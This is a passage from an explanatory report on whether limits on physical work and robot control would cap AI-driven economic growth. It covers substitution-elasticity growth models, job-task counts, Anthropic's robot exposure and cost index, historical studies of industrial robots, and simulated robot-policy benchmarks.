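The remote term is now close to zero, leaving only the 0.66 for in-person work, so output can never exceed 1/0.66, or about 1.52, however much anyone spends on data centres. At σ = 10, ρ is 0.9, so 1,000^0.9 is about 501, the bracket is about 171, and raising that to the power 1/0.9 gives an output of about 300. At exactly σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, R^0.34 × N^0.66, and output rises about tenfold.

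| σ | Output with R × 10 | Output with R × 100 | Output with R × 1,000 | Remote work's share of income with R × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 10 | 34% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 26 | 240 | 99% |
| 10 | 3.8 | 31 | 300 | 99.6% |

The results depend heavily on whether σ, the elasticity of substitution between remote and physical work, is 0.5 or 1, but hardly at all on whether it is 4 or 10. The dispute is therefore about whether σ is above or below 1. At σ = 0.5, the first tenfold increase in remote work delivers most of the gain in output, and a further hundredfold increase adds only about 5 percent.

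These figures leave out the people whose remote jobs disappeared. If half of them take up in-person work, that workforce grows from 66 to 83 percent of the original total, and output at σ = 0.5 reaches 1.9 times its original level instead of 1.5. If all of them do, it reaches 2.3 times. When physical work is the limit, retraining accountants as care workers raises output more than adding computers does. These estimates optimistically assume that a former accountant is as good at care work as the people already doing it.

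### What the pandemic can show about σ

No one has observed a 1,000-fold increase in remote work, so σ has to be estimated from smaller changes. Barnett uses the COVID-19 pandemic, when about a third of US workers switched to remote work within months. He reasons that if in-person tasks were hard to replace, output should have collapsed. It fell by about 9 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, partly because some people stopped working altogether. Fitting the formula to US data since 2008 gave him σ = 12.9, which he says to take with "a huge grain of salt".

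He also uses college-educated and other workers as a rough proxy for remote and in-person workers. In a meta-analysis of 682 estimates, most values of σ between these groups fell between 1 and 3, and the true value was nearer 4 after correcting for publication bias. For a pessimistic floor, he uses the σ between food and everything else, which studies often assume is about 0.5, since more housing is little use to someone who is starving. If half of displaced workers move to in-person jobs, this floor gives roughly a doubling of US GDP. His preferred value, σ = 10, gives more than a tenfold rise, which would mean growth above 25 percent a year if it happened over a decade.

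The pandemic evidence seems weak for this purpose. Only tasks that could be done remotely went online in 2020. Lawyers worked from home, while nurses, builders and warehouse staff mostly kept working in person, so we can learn little from the episode about how the economy would cope if their work became the scarce input. Large government payments also held up spending at the time. And, as Barnett acknowledges, official statistics may have missed a decline in quality, for example when a video call replaced a visit to the doctor.

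He considers a rival explanation, that σ may be ordinary while far more work could be done remotely than anyone had noticed. He thinks the distinction hardly matters, because AI could take over a great deal of work either way, but it makes a large difference to the size of the effect. If 60 percent of work were remote and σ were 0.5, the 1,000-fold increase would multiply output by 2.5 before any workers moved. That is a big change, but it is about a hundredth of the 300-fold rise at σ = 10.

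A deeper problem with estimating σ from past data and applying it to a shock of this size is that the formula holds σ constant however lopsided the mix of work becomes, while in a real economy σ may change. Suppose an economy has two trades. A unit of accountancy needs three remote hours and one in-person hour, a unit of bricklaying needs one remote hour and three in-person hours, and customers value a unit of either equally. With 400 hours of each kind of work, the economy produces 100 units of each, or 200 in total. If remote hours triple to 1,200, everyone moves into accountancy and output rises to 400 units. Over that whole range, an extra remote hour adds as much output as an extra in-person hour, so anyone measuring σ would find perfect substitution. Extrapolating to 1,000 times the original remote hours would predict a 500-fold rise in output. But output stops at 400 units, because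 each unit of accountancy needs one in-person hour and there are only 400 of those.

Barnett's high estimate could therefore be right about small shifts and still mislead about large ones. Researchers who include the physical side from the start tend to assume a σ below 1. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, split the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical one that need each other, and find that extra intelligence eventually adds almost nothing. AI gets cheaper much faster than physical equipment does, so in their account it automates intelligence tasks first and pushes people towards physical ones. When the sectors are perfect substitutes, they find that wages and output keep rising. Kording, a neuroscientist, told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, that at this broad level the sectors are "not very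 substitutable", because people still live in the physical world and need physical things. This is a plausible judgement about σ rather than a measurement of it.

### Weak links in past growth

Past automation provides a longer run of evidence. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary draft, puts Jones's weak-links argument into a task model in which every task is essential. People or machines can do any given task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. But the model sets the elasticity of substitution across tasks, σ, at 0.3, so no amount of one task makes up for a shortage of another.

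They defend a σ of 0.3 partly by citing economists' many estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Nearly all are below 1, and one meta-analysis argues for a mean of 0.3. In this model those estimates are upper limits on σ, because some of the observed substitution comes from machines taking over new tasks. They also cite the history of computing. If computing substituted easily for other inputs, its share of national income should have risen as it became cheap and plentiful, but the share fell from about 4.3 percent at the height of the dot-com boom to 3.0 percent now.

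Jones and Tonetti's σ and Barnett's are both elasticities of substitution, but they measure different things. Jones and Tonetti's applies while the set of tasks that machines can do stays fixed. Barnett's pandemic data come from a period when firms were moving tasks from one side of his line to the other. The fixed-set version seems more relevant to robotics, since the worry is that physical tasks won't join the set that machines can do.

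In Jones and Tonetti's account, automating a task does not raise productivity at first. A firm switches when the machine's cost has just fallen to the worker's, so it saves no money by switching then. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving while the worker mostly doesn't improve at that task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in the US private business sector have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950. At that pace, a machine that only matches a worker's cost today would do the job for about half the worker's cost in 20 years. If household robots follow the same pattern, their effect on output would come well after they first become competitive.

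Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth left after counting extra machines and extra hours of work. In the model, it equals a baseline, which is how fast people and everything else improve, plus capital's share of income times how much faster machines improve than people. For private business, that is −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year, which matches the official figure, and nearly all of it came from machines.

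Jones and Tonetti then consider what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken on no new tasks. By their count, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and about 81 percent in 2023. Without the new tasks, 87 percent of TFP growth between those dates disappears. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks makes those tasks so cheap that the economy spends nearly all its income on the rest. This result challenges the view that AI will transform the economy by becoming extremely good at office work alone.

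The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figure of 87 percent. With σ at 0.1 the figure is 57 percent, and with σ at 0.5 it is 134 percent, meaning that productivity would have fallen. The share of tasks that machines did in each decade comes from a list that ChatGPT's research tool compiled and labelled. If the true pace of automation was half what the tool reported, the minimum gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the result largely disappears. The calculation also assumes that firms automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti justify this by Moravec's paradox, which is weak support. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that the evidence for the paradox is thin and that AI researchers like it for its appealing story about evolution.

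### One-off gains and two simulated futures

The same framework gives a quick estimate of what cognitive AI could do alone. If AI did a set of tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and did them infinitely well, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This is the ceiling from the worked example, with s in place of α. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so perfect software automation adds about 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at about a third of GDP. Automating all of it perfectly would raise output by 18 percent at σ = 0.3 in their calculation (the formula gives closer to 19) and by 50 percent at σ = 0.5, and would more than triple output at σ = 0.75. The remaining two-thirds of GDP includes payments for buildings and machinery as well as for physical labour, so a robot that could move around and handle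 objects would relax only part of that constraint. The 18 percent figure also does not account for people who move from desk work to physical work.

That omission makes a big difference when few tasks are left. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if 5 percent of tasks always need people, infinite automation of the other 95 percent multiplies output by 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), or about 3.6. Their examples of tasks likely to need people for decades include calming an elderly patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. Binder also started from one task in 20 but found a 20-fold rise, because he let the whole workforce move into that task. If people start out doing every task, the two effects together raise output about 72-fold. A small remainder of physical work is therefore a loose limit on output, provided that people can move to it, while a remainder of a third or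 more of all work is a much tighter one.

In the second half of the paper, Jones and Tonetti project automation forward in two scenarios. In both, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take on more tasks, including research, which speeds up further automation. In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern for private business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

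A model that predicts infinite income no longer describes a real economy, but the two versions still give a useful range of possibilities. The fast one starts at 4.2 percent growth, about twice the actual rate, so it already departs from the data. Jones and Tonetti ran the slow one with every task eventually automated, with 3 percent of tasks never automated, and with a case in between, and the three paths look the same for 75 years. If the slow version is right, we won't be able to tell from decades of growth figures whether the last physical tasks are a permanent limit.

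*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) treats the paper as a good illustration of the two groups' disagreement, which it attributes largely to how seriously economists take weak links. But a low σ does not by itself imply slow growth. Epoch AI's larger model, *GATE* (2025), also assumes that tasks are hard to substitute, yet Potlogea and Ho report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that AI-driven growth surges in it more easily than expected. In GATE, AI can eventually do every task that people now do, so a weak link holds growth back only while it lasts, and the modeller has to choose how long that is.

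### If physical work only needs computing power

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo makes the most optimistic assumption about automation, that AI can eventually do any kind of work given enough computation, and works out where the economy ends up. He divides work into two kinds. Work is a "bottleneck" if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or its price, also grows without limit. Growing food, producing energy and delivering goods are likely examples. Work is "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it and without its price rising indefinitely, as may be true of crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics.

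His main result is that computers end up doing all the bottleneck work. Suppose they did only half of it and left the rest to people. The computers' half would expand year after year and the human half would not, so the human tasks would become so valuable that any amount of computing would be worth spending on them. Once computers can do everything essential, output takes the form

Y = A × (Q + H)

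where Q is the economy's computing power, H is human work measured by the computing it would take to replace it, and A converts computing into output. (The full version has an extra term for supplementary work.) People and computers used to multiply each other's output, and now they merely add. A worker earns the value of the computing they save, output grows at the rate of Q, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

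That limit is far off. Restrepo estimates the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then total roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸, or 100,000 to 10 million times the capacity of all existing computers.

Restrepo devotes one short paragraph of his premises to physical work. He assumes that computers can control machines wherever a task requires it, and he treats Q, where appropriate, as a bundle of energy and computation. These assumptions rule out a robotics bottleneck in the long run, but one can still occur during the transition. Restrepo distinguishes transitions limited by the supply of computers from those limited by know-how, and a robot that nobody can program well enough is a case of missing know-how. In a transition limited by know-how, people whose tasks machines can't yet do earn a large wage premium, which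 vanishes at once when the last of those tasks is automated. An electrician, for example, might earn high wages for 15 years and then lose the premium within a year.

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) assumes that physical tasks require far more computing than cognitive ones, and that at least one essential physical task requires an infinite amount, so people must always do it. If cognitive and physical work combine in the Cobb–Douglas form and physical work has a weight of one half, human labour receives half of all income for ever.

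The mathematics is sound, but the result depends more than it seems to on the choice of Cobb–Douglas, which sets σ at 1. At that value, a fixed supply of physical work slows growth without capping it. With Bara's figures (a weight of one half and computing power growing at 20 percent a year, continuously compounded), output would grow at about 10 percent a year forever with no robots. At any σ below 1, output would level off, and the share of income going to physical labour would approach 100 percent instead of 50. Bara's version is therefore an argument about how income is divided, and it offers little support for the idea that a lack of robots would prevent transformative growth.

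Bara adds a numerical example in which AI automates cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The 92-year figure assumes that each hour of physical work takes 10²¹ operations, that the economy has a billion hours of labour a year, and that the world starts with 10²² operations a year.

The starting figure has a units error. Earlier in the paper, 10²² is the world's AI capacity per *second*. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the annual figure should be about 3 × 10²⁹, and physical work then becomes automatable in 6 years. But the example compares global computing capacity with a billion hours of work, which only 500,000 full-time employees could do in a year. With the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, the date moves back out to 50 years. The example also has computing growing slowly, at about 22 percent a year, while Restrepo's figures of 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ recently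 imply about 50 percent. Bara says that dexterous tasks need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and 10²¹ an hour is near the top of that range.

| Change to Bara's example, each added to the ones above it | Years until computers could do the physical work |
|---|---|
| As published | 92 |
| Starting capacity converted from seconds to years | 6 |
| All the world's workers counted | 50 |
| Computing power growing 50 percent a year | 25 |
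| Physical work at the bottom of Bara's own range | 11 |

The answer ranges from 6 to 92 under reasonable corrections, so it isn't very informative. Bara calls the parameters rough estimates, and they also disagree with the other sources. He cites Erdil (2024), *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, for his range for robot tasks, but Erdil calls his own picture of automation speculative. In that article, Epoch AI puts the whole human brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the top of Bara's range for handling objects is 100 times the top of that range. For cognitive work, Bara assumes 10¹⁴ operations per hour, while Barnett assumes 10¹⁴ per second of a digital worker's time. Using Barnett's figure cuts the gap between physical and cognitive work from a factor of 10 million to about 3,000.

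A more basic doubt is whether robots are limited by computing power. Epoch AI finds that the largest manipulation models typically use about 1 percent as much training computation as frontier models in other fields, and concludes that compute doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 took about 6 × 10²² operations to train. At Bara's rate, the same amount of computation would do about 60 hours of physical work, or a week and a half of one person's time. If robots instead lack data or better methods, the cost of physical work could fall steeply in a few years, and a model that bases its date on growth in computing power will put it too early or too late.

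### From capability to GDP

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. With a spread that wide, the models are more useful for showing which beliefs are inconsistent than for making predictions. For example, someone who expects office AI to multiply output tenfold can't also believe that physical work is a large part of the economy, hard to substitute and slow to automate. The models can't predict σ after a 1,000-fold change in the mix of work, because no economy has been through one.

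These models also include very little detail about robots. Jones and Tonetti represent a machine's ability at a task with a single productivity number, which combines its control software, hands, reliability and price. Barnett's formula has no machines on the physical side. The models bear on step 2 of the argument but not on step 3, which is about whether control is the missing part.

The models also give levels of output, while public debate is about growth rates, and Moll and Imas recommend settling the level first. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year, and growth of 16.6 percent would multiply income by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30. In the worked example, if AI multiplied remote work by 1,000 over 15 years and ordinary growth of 2 percent a year continued, output would grow nearly 5 percent a year with σ = 0.5 and about 19 percent with σ = 1. The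 first figure is close to the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas think reasonable, though they reach it by a different method.

They show that a standard textbook growth model produces explosive growth with ordinary-looking parameter values, because automation replaces labour with capital and so removes labour as a limit. They then list five conditions that must all hold for this to happen in an actual economy within 10 to 15 years. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap, which fails if they turn to goods that need scarce physical inputs, messy jobs or human contact. There must be buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. And AI must automate research so thoroughly that technological progress itself accelerates sharply.

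Robots matter most to the first two. A company can install a new model overnight, but it has to buy, house and maintain a machine that lays bricks. Until it does, people will spend part of what they save on legal advice or software on houses that still need bricklayers. Moll and Imas think that this, Baumol's mechanism again, survives an explosion in capability, which they believe is already under way. They add that GDP may not count part of the benefit anyway. Better free advice, for example, raises welfare but doesn't necessarily add to anyone's sales.

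They have also bet money that US growth in real GDP per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win even if growth reached three times their baseline.

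## Job and price data

The growth models need an estimate of how much work is physical, which economists usually get from O*NET (the Occupational Information Network), a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It divides the US labour market into 800 to 1,000 occupations, depending on how one counts, and lists the tasks in each. A nurse's tasks, for example, include recording patients' symptoms and giving them medicines. The database contains about 19,000 task descriptions, as well as survey answers about working conditions, such as how often people in an occupation use email or work outdoors.

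O*NET does not record whether a person could do a task from home or whether a robot could do it. Researchers have to judge this from the descriptions, and recently they have used language models for much of that work. The resulting counts differ more than one would expect from studies that use the same database.

### Counting physical work

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) used the survey answers to rule out occupations that can't be done at home. It excluded an occupation if, for example, its average respondent used email less than once a month or dealt with violent people at least once a week, or if most respondents worked outdoors every day. The remaining occupations account for 37 percent of US jobs and 46 percent of all wages. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, the two economists regard 37 percent as an upper bound. They also applied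 the classification to 85 other countries and found lower shares in poorer ones, so cheap cognition alone would probably help poor countries less than rich ones.

For Epoch AI, Barnett had OpenAI's GPT-4o label individual tasks instead of occupations, and checked a small random sample by hand. This produced the 34 percent remote share in his growth model. The share is close to Dingel and Neiman's but doesn't confirm it, because theirs measures occupations. GPT-4o judged all five of an occupation's most important tasks to be remote in only 13 percent of occupations, and the top three in 18 percent.

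Barnett says the two counts differ because they had different purposes. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know which jobs workers could keep doing in a pandemic, when people temporarily accepted worse service. Barnett wanted to know what an AI agent with a computer might take over. Part of the gap may also arise because 13 percent is a share of occupations and 37 percent is a share of jobs, and some occupations employ far more people than others.

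Neither count measures physical work specifically, because much in-person work, such as keeping order in a classroom, isn't physical. The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, separates the two in *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), which classes 35 percent of US work hours as physical. Anthropic's later count is 46 percent. Barnett's method leaves 66 percent of tasks as in-person, so these figures imply that between about a fifth and a third of all work must be done in person but isn't physical. If AI could somehow do that work too, the ceiling on output at σ = 0.5 would rise from about 1.5 times today's level to between 2.2 and 2.9 times.

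Yee and colleagues then estimated how much of this work existing machines could do by comparing the level of human skill each task requires with what technology has demonstrated, including in laboratories. Software agents could in theory automate 44 percent of US work hours and robots 13 percent, or a little over a third of physical hours. "Robot" here covers any machine that does physical work, with or without AI. Yee and colleagues do not present these figures as a forecast, and they note that electricity took more than 30 years to spread.

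| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs that people could do entirely from home | 37% of US jobs, 46% of wages |
| Epoch AI | Tasks that a person could do remotely | 34% of tasks |
| Yee and colleagues | Hours that existing technology could take over, including laboratory demonstrations | 44% for agents, 13% for robots |
| Anthropic | Hours of physical work that robots can do in at least some settings | 34% of hours |

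The share of tasks that need no physical presence and the share of hours that robots could cover are both 34 percent, but the two figures are unrelated.

These are all shares of work as people do it now, and a share of hours is not a share of output. Dingel and Neiman warned in a piece for CEPR, a European network of economists, that jobs people can do at home and jobs they can't do at home probably depend on each other. That agrees with step 2 but fits poorly with Barnett's reading of the pandemic.

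### How Anthropic scored the robots

Anthropic's robot exposure index, from September 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to say which physical tasks robots can do. Anthropic defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act, which takes in self-driving cars and warehouse carts as well as arms and humanoids. The method has several stages, which the Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, describes. The researchers went through about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks and separated physical tasks from the rest. They then asked in what kind of place a robot could do each physical task today:

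- a place designed around the robot, such as an assembly line;
- a reasonably orderly place, such as a warehouse;
- an unpredictable place, such as a city street.

Finally, they weighted each task by the time it takes and the number of people in the occupation. Physical tasks made up 46 percent of working hours. Robots could do 74 percent of that in at least one of the three settings, or 34 percent of all working hours, as shown in the table.

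*Physical AI: The Economics of Putting Robots to Work* (Palihapitiya, 2026), an investor's analysis, reports that about two-thirds of the 34 percent of hours that robots could do are in spaces built for robots. That leaves roughly 11 percent in warehouses, streets and other places where people also work, which is close to McKinsey's 13 percent. The match may be a coincidence, since McKinsey counts laboratory demonstrations. Still, much of the apparent disagreement between 13 and 34 percent could depend on whether an estimate includes tasks that a robot can do only after someone has rebuilt the workspace.

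Scores vary widely across occupations. Driving and warehouse jobs score high, and robots can do 97 percent of packers' tasks. Nursing and general repair score low even in highly controlled surroundings. Robots or language models could do the work that takes up about 80 percent of working time. Of the remaining 20 percent, about 12 points (46 minus 34) must be physical work beyond today's robots, unless language models can help with it. The rest would be highly interpersonal work.

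All these figures are estimates, and a language model made many of them. The Japanese technology writer 中村 (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, points out that Anthropic used its own Claude models to analyse the jobs, the time each task takes, the robots' abilities and the costs. In some cases Claude inferred a robot's ability from examples of similar work. The task descriptions are probably the weak point. A database entry for repairing a leaking pipe leaves out that the pipe is behind a washing machine and the valve has rusted shut, and those details are most of what makes the job hard for a robot. Such errors would inflate the 74 percent, although the estimates for a few occupations could just as easily be too low.

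### What it costs to replace an hour of work

The index measures cost as well as ability. For each task, Anthropic estimated the yearly cost of having robots do the same amount of work as a person, and compared it with the person's pay. The estimate includes buying and installing the robot, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. Robots were cheaper for 0.3 percent of work. They can compete on cost in some occupations, such as packing, but not in welding. Robots with cameras can weld well, but a welder also moves large parts into place, climbs ladders and inspects the result. Automating those tasks as well would cost about five times the welder's pay.

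Robot prices have fallen by about 3 percent a year. If that continues, they will be about 70 percent lower in 40 years (0.97^40 ≈ 0.30), which is the reduction that Palihapitiya reports is necessary for robots to be cheaper for 10 percent of work. The share would grow slowly at first. A 20 percent fall, which would take about seven years, would raise it only from 0.3 to 0.8 percent. Even after a 70 percent fall, robots would be cheaper for less than a third of the work they can already do, so the typical task on Anthropic's list must now cost more than three times as much by robot as by hand.

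The 40-year estimate is unreliable. The calculation holds wages fixed, but step 2 predicts that wages for physical work will rise if AI makes office work abundant, which would make it easier for robots to undercut human workers. Cost here also means cost per unit of work, so a robot that gets faster becomes cheaper even if its purchase price stays the same. In Anthropic's faster scenario, rapid progress in robotics makes costs fall up to four times as quickly, and the 10 percent mark arrives around 2040. The table shows how much the date depends on the two assumptions. Its robot cost declines are adjusted for inflation.

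| Yearly fall in the cost of robot work | Years to a 70% fall relative to wages, with wages fixed | The same, with wages rising 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40 | 27 |
| 6% | 19 | 16 |
| 12% | 9 | 8 |

*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) reports that the price of industrial robots in six rich countries roughly halved between 1990 and 2005, while the price adjusted for quality improvements fell by about 80 percent, or about 10 percent a year. The adjusted price is arguably the better guide to cost per unit of work, and at that pace a 70 percent fall would take about 11 years. But those were standard robot arms for car and electronics factories, and a machine for changing bed linen may not get cheaper as fast.

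The 0.3 percent is also hard to interpret because it is a share of the work in O*NET, which describes work that people still do. When a robot becomes clearly cheaper at a task, as happened with most spot welding on car bodies, firms buy the robot, the job shrinks, and the task gradually drops out of the count. If firms switched as soon as it saved them money, the share of human work that robots could do more cheaply would always be zero, however good robots became. The small figure is therefore better evidence that firms have mostly adopted robots where they save money than of how far robots have advanced. The study's estimates of how much the share would grow if robots cost 20, 50 or 70 percent less are more informative.

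### Is the obstacle price or control?

Taken at face value, the index implies that robots can already do three-quarters of physical tasks and that cost prevents their use. This would contradict step 3, the claim that control is the missing input. But most of the items in Anthropic's cost estimate depend partly on control.

In an invented example, a worker costs an employer $60,000 a year. A robot costs $30,000 a year to own, maintain and power, but works at half the worker's speed, so the job needs two. One supervisor, who also costs $60,000, can watch four robots, which adds $15,000 per robot. Replacing the worker then costs 2 × ($30,000 + $15,000) = $90,000, or 1.5 times the cost of the worker. If the robot's own costs fell by half, the total would be $60,000 and the employer would break even. If the robot's costs instead stayed the same, but better software let it work at human speed with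 one supervisor for every 20 robots, the total would be $30,000 + $3,000 = $33,000. That is 63 percent less than $90,000, most of the way to the 70 percent fall that Anthropic's projection requires.

Similar reasoning applies to the two-thirds of robot-ready work that is in purpose-built spaces. Employers build those spaces because the robots' software can't handle ordinary ones. The reasoning probably applies to the welder as well, since a firm has to buy separate machines to weld, fetch and inspect when no controller can do all three.

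Hardware still accounts for some of the gap. McKinsey's researchers estimate that an advanced humanoid that is safe around people cost $150,000 to $500,000 in the United States in 2025, and think that the cost must fall to $20,000 to $50,000 for large-scale adoption. Better software will not bring about that fall of nearly 90 percent. Binder's estimate of a six-week payback assumed a robot costing $30,000. Most humanoids also run for only two to four hours on a charge. Yee and colleagues name dexterity and mobility as the main hurdles, and attribute them to motors and mechanical range as well as to control.

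The cost data seriously weaken a strong version of step 3, in which robot bodies are good enough, prices are acceptable and only the software is missing. They are still consistent with a weaker version, in which better control is the one improvement that would cut several of the costs at once. The 0.3 percent figure combines all the costs, so it can't be used to determine how much of the gap is due to control. That would require a task-by-task breakdown of how the total cost changes when speed and supervision match the best that human operators achieve with the same machine.

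Hiring data also provide a little evidence. Yee and colleagues find that US job advertisements mention nursing and electrical work more often than they used to, and routine writing and research less often. One would expect this shift if AI were making cognitive work cheaper and pushing demand towards physical work, but an ageing population and a wave of construction would also produce it.

### What industrial robots did to output and jobs

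Estimates of what robots could do are easier to trust if past robots had similar effects. Graetz and Michaels compared industries that installed many industrial robots with industries that installed few, in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Because successful firms may buy more robots anyway, Graetz and Michaels also used the share of each industry's work in 1980, before most firms had robots, that consisted of tasks robots could later do. A firm's success can't influence that measure. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, or about 5 percent over 14 years. Prices fell in the industries that adopted robots. Total hours of work did not fall significantly, though the share going to low-skilled workers did.

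Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found a more negative effect in the United States in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They scored each local labour market's exposure to robots by which industries its people worked in and how quickly robots had spread in those industries. To avoid mistaking the effects of an American slump or boom for those of robots, they used the spread of robots in European countries. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. In a country where 60 percent of people work, that means 60 more robots and 200 fewer jobs per 100,000 people, or a little over three jobs lost per robot.

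Later studies of other countries found more mixed results. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, found no effect on total employment in Germany between 1994 and 2014. Factory jobs disappeared, but service jobs replaced them, and factories shrank by hiring fewer young people rather than by laying off workers. In Japan, Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito found that falling robot prices increased employment, apparently because cheaper production let firms sell more. Studies of individual firms also tend to find job gains, since firms that buy robots usually grow. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo used French data to show that these gains can be misleading, because the firms that adopted robots took business from competitors, which cut jobs, and employment in the industry as a whole fell.

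The studies differ far more on jobs than on productivity, which matters more for the question of transformative AI. They find that robots raise productivity, but modestly. A gain of 0.36 points a year is respectable for one kind of machine, but it is not transformative.

Over the past 50 years, jobs that were more exposed to robots had larger declines in pay and employment than other jobs, according to Anthropic's index. Comparing more and less exposed workers is a common way to separate the effect of a technology from trade policy or the business cycle, as Anthropic explains in an earlier study of language models and employment. Here the comparison only partly separates them, because the exposed workers were also more likely to be men, to have less education and to earn less, and those groups did worse for other reasons too, including competition from imports and the decline of trade unions.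 The record fits the view that robots displace workers, but it does not show how much of the decline robots caused.

The same record shows that over the past 50 years, robots have each year become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work that they previously couldn't. If that rate continued, the share still out of reach would halve roughly every 34 years, and the 26 percent of physical work that robots can't do in any setting today would fall to about 13 percent in 2060. For the constraint to disappear within a decade, progress would have to be much faster than it has been.

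Fixed-task robot arms are a poor guide to what general-purpose robots would do. The United States added only about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so the estimates describe a small change, and extrapolating them to one robot per worker would repeat the problem with estimating σ from the pandemic. The arms also did a narrow set of jobs, mostly welding, painting and moving parts in car and electronics factories. When German factories stopped hiring young people, there were still service jobs that no robot could do. A robot that can learn any manual task could also do the jobs that displaced workers move into, which would make both the gain in output and the loss of pay larger than the historical figures imply.

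A firm that installs a robot arm on a car line has to recover the cost of programming and fixtures from that one line, which is why robots are concentrated in large factories that make the same thing for years. If a general controller needed only a few days of demonstrations for each new job, small workshops could afford robots they don't consider now, and forecasts based on past price trends for fixed arms would be too pessimistic. But if it needed weeks of tuning and a person standing by at each new site, robots would mostly remain in large factories.

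## Simulated benchmarks

A general controller that often succeeds at new jobs without tuning will largely need less tuning for each one. Most published success rates for robot policies come from simulation, where researchers can start every trial from exactly the same position and run thousands of trials without resetting the objects by hand.

### How a benchmark runs

A physics engine is a program that calculates, in small steps of time, how objects move, collide and slide. A benchmark adds a set of tasks, recorded demonstrations for training, fixed starting positions and a scoring rule. In LIBERO, one of the most widely used benchmarks, a single robot arm works at a table. A typical task is to pick up a can of alphabet soup and put it in a basket. LIBERO has 130 tasks, but developers usually report results on four groups of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

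*How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers fine-tune a policy on LIBERO's 50 demonstrations per task. In each trial, the simulator loads a stored starting position, draws the camera images and passes them to the policy with the written instruction. The policy returns an action chunk, the physics engine computes the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or time runs out. The simulator tracks every object's position, so it can check success automatically. The score is the share of successes over 2,000 trials, 50 on each of 40 tasks. The simulated clock normally stops while the policy computes, so a policy's slowness doesn't lower its score.

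| Benchmark | What it tests | Leading results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | One arm at a table, with varied layouts, objects, goals and task lengths | Above 98% success |
| CALVIN | Chains of five instructions, in a scene that was not in the training data | More than 4.0 instructions completed in a row, out of 5 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Tasks for two arms | 92.1% success in the easy setting, as of March |
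| SimplerEnv | Simulated copies of two real robot set-ups, for policies trained on real recordings | No single figure, since each robot has its own tasks |

CALVIN's score makes a policy look closer to perfect than it is. If a policy were equally likely to succeed at every instruction, an average of 4.0 would mean a success rate of about 93 percent per instruction, but only about 68 percent for the whole chain.

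### Four conditions for a score to show progress

*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) surveys 582 papers published between 2023 and May 2026. It argues that a benchmark score is evidence of progress only if four conditions hold, and they work well as questions to ask of any new result:

1. Does the benchmark still separate the best models, or do they all score near the maximum?
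2. Do the measurements cover the ability that the developers claim, or only whether the robot finished the task?
3. Did the tests on real robots follow a standard procedure, so that readers can compare papers?
4. If the developers draw conclusions about real robots from simulation, has anyone checked that simulator against the physical set-up?

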